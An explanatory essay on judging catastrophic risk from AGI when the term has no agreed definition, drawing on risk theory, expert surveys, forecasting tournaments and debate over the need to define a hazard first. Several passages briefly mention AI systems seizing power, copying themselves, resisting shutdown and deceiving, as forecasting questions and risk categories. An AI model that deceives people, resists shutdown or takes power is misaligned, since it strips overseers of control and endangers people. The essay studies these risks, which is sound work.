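# Assessing catastrophic risk from a capability that has no agreed definition

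## What does it mean for a hazard to have no agreed definition?

Governments, companies and scientists often have to judge the chance of catastrophe from something that has no agreed definition. Health agencies prepare for a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet found. Diplomats negotiate over cyberweapons without agreeing on what counts as one. AI developers write safety plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and forecasters estimate when it will arrive and how likely that is. Some critics argue that this work is unsound because nobody can measure the risk of something before defining it, while some practitioners think they need no definition beyond a reliable test for the dangerous ability.

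Both sides use three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *hazard* is a thing or capability that could cause harm. *Risk* covers what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. A *capability* is what a system, organism or tool can bring about under stated conditions. For example, a virus that can pass through the air between caged ferrets has that capability even if it never leaves the laboratory.

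Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Their informal equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, implies that adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. They counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is safer than one who does not. By that reasoning, even a vague warning has some value.

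### Risk as a set of triplets

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick were risk analysts who worked on nuclear power, and their paper supplied a definition of risk that engineers still learn. An analyst, they argued, has three questions to answer. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, which the analyst pairs with a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is the whole list:

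R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it erases a difference that matters a great deal for catastrophes. A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both give one expected death, yet few people would treat them as the same problem. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much, with catastrophic risk at the far end.

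Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. They add in a footnote that a hazard is the same set without the probabilities. Defining a hazard in their scheme therefore means listing scenarios and their damages. People who cannot agree on what a hazard is will write different lists before anyone has estimated a probability.

Even people who agree on what a hazard is cannot list every scenario in which it causes harm. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 assessment of accidents at nuclear plants, argued that the possible scenarios are infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. Any alternative to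 building reactors also carries risks, and the analysis of those risks will be just as incomplete, so incompleteness alone is no reason to favour one choice over another.

They also proposed a repair in which the analyst adds one more category, s with the index N+1, for every scenario that nobody has thought of. This makes the list logically complete, and the analyst then has to decide what probability to give the new category. The analyst always has one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would already have been moved to the main list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, then applies as it would to any other scenario. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a chapter in a university textbook, still teaches the same extra scenario.

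Suppose, for illustration, that reactors of one type have run for a combined 1,000 years with no accident from outside the list, and that such accidents occur at random at a constant rate. If the rate were one in 100 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, so the analyst can dismiss that rate. If it were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be e⁻⁰·¹, about 90 percent, so the record would hardly count against it. A clean record can therefore rule out frequent surprises but is weak evidence against rare ones, and a technology only a few years old has too short a record to rule out much.

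The repair also depends on a condition that Kaplan and Garrick did not need to spell out for reactors. Observers can enter "it has not happened yet" as evidence only if they can tell whether it has happened. Engineers can recognise a reactor accident that they failed to foresee, but people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". A reader who accepts their case would count one arrival where most forecasters count none. Kaplan and Garrick built their theory of probability on comparing "two meaningful statements", either of which a person may find more likely. "AGI will arrive by 2030" is meaningful in this sense only once someone has said what would make it true.

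### Three kinds of missing definition

The phrase "no agreed definition" covers three situations that call for different remedies. One can tell them apart by asking what would settle the disagreement.

Discovering a future pandemic pathogen would end the uncertainty about what it is, because the category is clear and only the organism is unknown. Epidemiologists agree well enough on what a pandemic is, and on what it means for an organism to cause one, that the World Health Organization can plan under a placeholder name, Disease X, without knowing which organism it will be. Once the organism appears, scientists can identify it quickly. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 within two weeks of the first public reports of the outbreak, and laboratories everywhere could then test for the same virus.

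People who know exactly what a piece of code does can still disagree about whether it is a cyberweapon, because they dispute what the term covers. No further discovery about the code would settle that. Almost everyone would include Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and that security researchers exposed in 2010. Opinions differ on commercial spyware, programs that only copy files, and the tools that companies pay testers to use against their own networks, since an intruder could use the same tools. The parties could settle the question by agreeing on a definition, if their interests allowed it.

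People disagree about what AGI is. Some define it by the range of tasks a system can perform, others by its economic output, and others by its ability to learn what nobody taught it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, which on his view no amount of output could establish. These definitions use different scales, and a system can move far along one without moving along another. There is also no existing system that every camp accepts as a clear example of AGI, as Stuxnet is of a cyberweapon. People have to choose a scale before they can set a useful threshold, and the choice depends on what they want to use the term for.

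Confusing the three leads both planners and sceptics to argue badly. A planner who defends AGI forecasts by pointing out that health agencies also prepare for the unknown is relying on a different case, in which everyone will recognise the event when it comes. A sceptic who dismisses all talk of AI catastrophe because "AGI" is vague makes a similar mistake, since arms-control negotiators routinely work with disputed boundaries and some of the harms they fear are definite.

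### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, classified the ways knowledge can fall short of what risk analysis requires in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). He separated confidence about probabilities from confidence about possible outcomes. Each can be high or low, which gives four conditions.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes contested or unknown |
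|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in this grid than in the rest of the discussion. It covers only cases in which analysts can confidently fill in every column of Kaplan and Garrick's list. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but lack good grounds for assigning probabilities. Under ambiguity, the outcomes themselves are in dispute. Stirling's example is the controversy over genetically modified crops, in which the parties mostly disagreed about what counted as harm, rather than about the likelihood of an agreed harm. The candidates included damage to human health, ecosystems, small farmers' livelihoods and public control over seeds. Unlike uncertainty about whether an outcome will occur, ambiguity can persist after it has occurred. Ignorance includes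 the possibility of harms and mechanisms that nobody has listed.

The pandemic pathogen belongs mainly under uncertainty. Planners know what a pandemic does to a population, but they have only a thin historical record from which to estimate how often one occurs. The case also falls partly under ignorance, because even a clear category can turn out to be too narrow. Stirling lists the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, the group of brain diseases that includes mad cow disease, among the hazards that first drew notice outside formal risk assessment. The leading explanation for these diseases is a misfolded protein, with no virus or bacterium involved. An agency that had defined its unknown pathogen as an unknown microbe would have searched for the wrong kind of cause.

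Cyberweapons fall under ambiguity. Records of attacks are plentiful, but an analyst who counts espionage tools as weapons and one who counts only programs that break machinery will get different totals from the same records. AGI is problematic on both axes of the grid, which places it under ignorance. That label fits only in part, because researchers have already imagined many AGI scenarios in detail. The more distinctive problem is the one Stirling describes under ambiguity, since people may look back on a given year and still disagree about whether AGI arrived in it.

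Stirling warns against reading the grid as an objective sorting of hazards, since how people regard a body of knowledge is partly subjective. In the case of AGI, a forecaster who has fixed a private definition faces ordinary uncertainty and can honestly give odds. The ambiguity appears when a government averages the odds of ten such forecasters, whose definitions may differ.

Stirling disagrees with the nuclear analysts Kaplan and Garrick about whether a number is always available. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, and concluded that a person short of data has nothing else to use. They added that two rational people with the same total information must arrive at the same assessment. Stirling accepts that anyone can assign a subjective probability under uncertainty, but argues that this cannot produce one authoritative figure, and that regulators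 have been surprised by hazards when they assumed it could. Stirling has the stronger case for a hazard without an agreed definition, because the agreement Kaplan and Garrick expect depends on shared information, which people lack when they mean different things by a scenario.

### What the definitions of AGI were for

AGI does not suffer from a shortage of definitions. Several are in use, and their authors wanted them for different jobs.

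In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI by performance and generality to provide a common vocabulary for comparing systems and tracking progress. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks, "Competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. They set out a separate scale for autonomy, arguing that the danger from a system depends partly on how much people let it do unsupervised. They did not supply a set of tests for placing a system on a level, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later tried to fill that gap with a scored definition.

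A great deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was not to include it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which states an ambition and would be hard to litigate. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers can use documents to argue over a profit figure, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a narrow product could earn that much and a dangerous one could earn nothing. In October 2025, the companies announced new terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

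Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump's adoption of the phrase as a rebranding of AI with "an existing term of art".

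The executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but kept the definition already in federal law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) advised clients that the order changes terminology, and that the scope of the law will stay the same unless Congress amends the statutes. Congress may yet do so. Dickey (2026) explained in *AI by any other name* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of the new term.

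The order's purpose was promotional. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's explanation that the new name better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Under the borrowed definition, a program that recommends films is Super Intelligence. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that, in the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence as one type of AI. Under the executive branch's definition, their proposal would appear to outlaw film recommendations.

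Officials do not use the term "Super Intelligence" consistently. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then reverts to "AI" four times, and an Energy Department announcement in which half of the 12 listed projects have "AI" in their names. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage returns to the researchers' meaning but leaves the bar undefined. A federal report on the risks of Super Intelligence could therefore be about software that offices have used for decades or about a machine that may not exist.

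These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose that a model does most office work as well as the median professional, but its maker cannot find a way to earn much from it. Morris and colleagues would call it Competent AGI. It would not qualify as AGI under the reported contract terms. A federal agency would have to call it Super Intelligence, under a definition that also covers spam filters. Lieu probably would not call it Super Intelligence. None of these four verdicts depends on a factual error about the model, and none gives the probability that it will help someone cause a disaster. Only Morris and colleagues considered danger when they wrote their definition, and they left it for further assessment.

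An assessor who wants that probability could insist on a better definition first, or could leave the term undefined and test the model for the particular abilities that would make a disaster possible. The first option is necessary only if people must agree on what a hazard is before they can say anything sound about how likely it is and how bad it would be. The second may not be sufficient, because a system might pass every test and still have the ability the assessor feared.

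## How much do risk estimates change with the definition?

Disputes over the definition of advanced AI would hardly matter to an assessor if forecasters gave much the same answer under every reasonable definition. Survey researchers can check this by randomly assigning different wordings of a question to experts within one group. A large difference between the answers must then come from the wording, because the experts who received each version were chosen at random.

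### Two descriptions of full automation

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of them, 2,778 people, took part in its survey, which asked in two ways how soon machines would outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

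One version of the question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents were told to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore roles such as jury service where being human is an advantage. The first version received 1,714 answers and the second 774.

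Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 69 years later. By comparison, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved only 13 years since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Earlier surveys also found a gap, which was 104 years in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, again long after high-level machine intelligence.

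Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The occupation question also came last in a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Having just thought of such a job, they may well have given a later date for all jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that people expect society to bar AI from at least one job. That would explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction to set adoption aside.

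The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the definition, the preamble and the preceding questions all changed together. The 69-year gap is therefore the combined effect of all three changes. An experiment that put the series of occupations before the task question would help to separate the explanations.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations. Opinion on occupations was also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents had probabilities near zero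 and another had probabilities near one. Respondents could have produced this pattern by interpreting the question differently or by disagreeing about the technology. Adamczewski's combined estimate from both questions reaches 50 percent in 2073. Most readers will have seen only the earlier date from the task question, because that result had been reported far more widely.

Some of the variation comes from how the question is asked rather than from the definition. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated the years, while the other half received fixed years and estimated the probabilities. On the task question, which used the same definition in both formats, respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

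In other cases, a change of definition should change the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave an even chance of automating 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years. The stricter threshold doubles the wait, which is consistent because the last few tasks may be the hardest. But either threshold could be described as "nearly all human work". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" by 2060. That phrase could cover either threshold.

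These estimates are old, and forecasts have changed since. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. They also warn that people compare forecasts of AGI with forecasts of "transformative AI", which could remake the economy without being general. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed to serious people who had claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI already existed, and to others who still put it a decade or more away. Averaging those views would not give a meaningful date, because the first group is not predicting a future event.

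### Wording and the size of the risk

Estimating risk takes more than a date for a capability. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before it met either definition. The survey included direct questions about that outcome, again in several wordings, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reproduces. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. A third added a 100-year limit to the first.

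The median answers were 5, 10 and 5 percent. These are incoherent as a single set of beliefs, because loss of control is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be larger than the first. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to picture. Still, these researchers' risk estimates varied less than their predicted dates. The medians differed by only a factor of two, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged only from 41 to 51 percent across the three versions.

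AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the survey's 5 percent estimate refers to literal extinction and how much to other kinds of permanent disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. A newspaper that reports a "5 percent chance of extinction" is therefore using a narrower definition than the survey question did.

The format of the answer can change estimates far more than any of this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which some college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were so confused, for two reasons. Someone who meant one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would enter 0 or 1, and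 the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest's. These are good reasons to think that 5 percent did not stand for one in a million, but they do not show how much a different format would have changed the researchers' answers.

Two similar questions can also have different correct answers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. A person can reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, counting only the known star, and 4/6 when asked whether one could come up, counting the possible stars too. An expert who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent might mean the risk that the evidence supports or the risk that it cannot rule out.

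### What a shared definition leaves in dispute

If loose wording causes most of the disagreement about AI risk, experts who accept the same definition should give much more similar estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counted 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They all forecast the same outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explained that a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years, and that a separate question covered extinction. The participants exchanged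 arguments in teams and were paid for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), reported that few participants changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where specialists gave a 3 percent chance of extinction and superforecasters 0.38 percent. These AI estimates differed eightfold even though "extinction" is about as clear as a definition can be.

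There are reasons to doubt both groups. The superforecasters had built their track record on questions that resolve within about two years. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. After 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given a 21.4 percent chance to the result that models achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3 percent. This counts against the superforecasters as judges of AI progress, but a benchmark score is weak evidence about whether AI will kill people.

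The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the concerned group worked a median of 31 hours and the sceptics 80. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million for at least a million years.

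| Outcome | Concerned group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

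The sceptics hardly changed their estimates in response to argument, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs credited the new public attention to AI risk after GPT-4. The two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, so this forecast cannot explain the gap in their risk estimates. If every such catastrophe required AI of the kind in the last row, the medians would imply that the risk once such AI exists is about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in all relevant domains. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would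 develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Even so, the apparent size of the disagreement depended on the outcome chosen. Replacing permanent collapse with the death of 60 percent of humanity raised the sceptics' estimate about eightfold, far more than eight weeks of debate had. The two groups' estimates were nearly the same on the 1,000-year question, which also counted a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Because that question changed both the harms and the period, we cannot tell which mattered more, but the sceptics spread their probability over the centuries, while the concerned group placed most of theirs before 2100.

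Agreeing on a precise definition made the estimates comparable but also left out much of what some worried people feared. Forecasters need a resolution criterion, a rule that decides whether a prediction came true. The institute first wanted to count the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a phrase from the philosopher Toby Ord, but could not write a satisfactory criterion for it. A reader named Ryan objected that the narrower definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected. In his scenarios, AI systems seize power while the economy grows and many people survive, so they would not count. The institute accepted that it needed better wording for "AI takeover".

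Even a precisely worded question about the next few years can be ambiguous. One of the participants' best tests was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and resist being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked what resisting shutdown required. An AI might pass by renting servers from several companies and restarting any copy that someone switched off, or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two judges could therefore resolve the question differently for the same system.

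### Rating named harms without defining AGI

Assessors can avoid the word AGI by asking about particular harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks, from privacy loss and fraud to weapons development, would do between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study had three rounds, partly to remove disagreements that came only from misread definitions.

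For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that organisations would continue their existing practices, and another assuming that they would adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. With existing practices, the experts estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks. With safeguards, five were still above 10 percent and all 24 were above 5 percent.

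The highest average estimate, 21.5 percent (95 percent interval: 16.9 to 26.4), was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-replication. The main advantage of this method is that respondents can give an estimate without deciding whether such a system would be AGI. A government can also match each named harm to an agency that might prevent it.

The study shifted the problem of definition from the technology to the harm. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an event of that size would count as catastrophic, as would the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues concede that the severity levels may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. The scale also did not fit the risk to the welfare of AI systems, because none of the ten areas of harm covered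 AI systems as victims. Several experts commented that their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the framing, and the study's main severity chart leaves it out.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding up the 24 figures would count some events more than once. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If they were mostly the same few events under different headings, the chance could be little more than 21.5 percent, the figure for the largest risk.

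MIT argued in its public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they describe the figures as averages of beliefs that nobody has calibrated against real frequencies, and the 10 percent threshold as a convenient way to compare risks. Small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across that threshold. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, although the top three risks have the same average severity to two decimal places.

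### Joining numbers from different definitions

Toner argues that the different meanings of AGI have begun to make it harder for people to reason together about advanced AI. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term gave a clear enough direction while AI was far from all of them. But AI has since become superhuman at some things while staying weak at others, so it now meets some definitions and falls well short of others. If it had improved evenly, it might have met them all at about the same time. One person in a discussion may now mean a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a conscious machine built like a brain, while all three believe they are discussing the same thing.

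She recommends naming the milestone that matters and saying why. For example, fully automated AI research could set off very rapid progress, and AI that can maintain its own energy and chip supply would no longer need people. She would still use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because the milestones it covers are still distant. One of her readers replied that people were already stretching that word too. It is also a weaker choice now that US federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

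The damage is easiest to see in arithmetic. An estimate of catastrophe from AGI usually has two parts, the probability that AGI arrives and the probability of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying them is valid only if "AGI" means the same thing in both. Suppose that three forecasters use different definitions and give these invented numbers for the same period:

| Forecaster's definition of AGI | Probability that AI meets it | Probability of catastrophe if it does | Product |
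|---|---|---|---|
| Does most office work as well as a typical employee | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Matches leading experts at all mental work | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Can run an economy without people | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The forecasters disagree greatly about whether AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be, but their final risk estimates differ by little more than a factor of two. A looser definition is easier to meet but describes a less dangerous system, so the differences partly cancel.

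Suppose an official hears from the first forecaster that AGI is 90 percent likely, and from the third that AGI would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The official multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 and reports a risk of 0.18, which is nine times the highest of the three forecasters' estimates. This is equivocation, because the two forecasters use "AGI" in different senses. The same error can also make the risk look too low. Someone who multiplies the third forecaster's 0.1 probability of AGI by the first forecaster's 0.01 probability of catastrophe given AGI will report a risk of 0.001, a ninth of the lowest estimate.

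## Must a hazard be defined before its risk can be assessed?

An official who multiplies one forecaster's probability of AGI by another's probability of catastrophe could avoid the error by settling on one definition of AGI first. Some philosophers and safety engineers go further and hold that people cannot soundly assess the risk of anything until they have defined it.

### The case for defining first

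The oldest version of the argument is in Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he does not know what virtue is, so he cannot know what it is like, just as someone with no idea who Meno is could not know whether he is handsome or rich. "Could AGI cause a catastrophe?" is also a question about what something is like. On Socrates's principle, which scholars call the priority of definition, nobody can know the answer before knowing what AGI is.

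According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates required a definition of reverence to name a feature that every kind of reverence has, that nothing else has, and that has explanatory power. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on to define AGI would fail the last requirement, since profit is at most a result of what an AI system can do.

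In the *Euthyphro*, as Cohen explains in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder and defends this as pious. Socrates asks whether he knows enough about piety to be sure that he is not acting impiously. A government that halted AI research because AGI is dangerous would face the same challenge, since it would impose large costs because of something it could not explain. Socrates also remarks that people can settle disagreements about numbers by counting and about weights by using scales, but they have no such procedure for disagreements about what is just, and so become enemies.

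In safety engineering, a hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, its intended use and its operating conditions. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that most assessments of AI leave this description out. She borrowed a remedy from developers of self-driving cars, who write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car should drive properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so nobody can say whether it is safe without naming the conditions.

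Khlaaf measures risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by its severity, and both depend on use. If a language model invents a drug dose, the error does little harm to a novelist but could kill a nurse's patient. How often people ask for doses also depends on who they are. An analyst who knows only that the model is "general" cannot estimate either factor. Khlaaf therefore calls the evaluation of general models without a stated operating domain "intractable" and wants a separate assessment for each intended use. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle.

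Analysts also cannot make up for the missing description with statistics on component failures, as they often can with hardware. Mechanical parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Machine learning makes this harder still, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

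The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres applied this reasoning to AGI in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that the attempt to build a machine for every task has produced "unscoped and thus unsafe" systems. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. If a company advertises an algorithm that can learn and act in any environment, there are no standard conditions, so nobody can design tests to show what it is fit for.

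Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that when researchers leave a goal underspecified, they can end up with claims that no result could refute and tests that may not measure the intended ability. The paper also describes a "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn any task, and its performance on data it did not see in training. These could be very different hazards. A system that performs 1,000 known tasks is easier to prepare for than one that can teach itself a task nobody listed.

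If these critics are right, an estimate of the risk from AGI does not specify a particular system, use, or set of conditions, so it is hard to name an observation that would show the estimate to be wrong.

### Specifying a system is not defining a category

The engineering argument is sound, but it shows only that an assessor needs a description of the system under assessment, not that AGI must be defined first. Regulators can certify an airliner by examining its design and intended use, without settling whether a drone or a balloon also counts as an aircraft. Likewise, an assessor can describe a particular AI model, the tools it can use and the people who have access to it, and leave open whether it is AGI. Khlaaf herself thought it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first assess a general model for every conceivable task.

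Proving safety also takes much more than finding danger. An assessor must examine all 1,000 uses of a model to show that it is safe in them, but needs only one use in which it does serious harm to show that it is dangerous. Without a defined use, an assessor therefore can't certify that the model is safe but can still find that it is dangerous. If nobody can test an unscoped system for safety, nobody can use such tests to show that its catastrophic risks are small. This applies to Gebru and Torres, who also argue, perhaps rightly, that companies talk about existential risk to escape accountability for the harm they already do.

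An operating domain is also of limited help against deliberate misuse, because it describes the uses a developer intends and a terrorist has no reason to keep to them. An assessor worried about biological weapons has to find out what the model can do outside those uses.

The case for requiring a specification is strongest when someone makes a promise. *ToB NTIA Comments*, submitted to a US government agency by Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, argues that AI accountability can work without legal standards, but only for assessing "already specified claims". Auditors can check a developer's claim that a product is safe for hospital use, but not an unqualified claim that it is safe.

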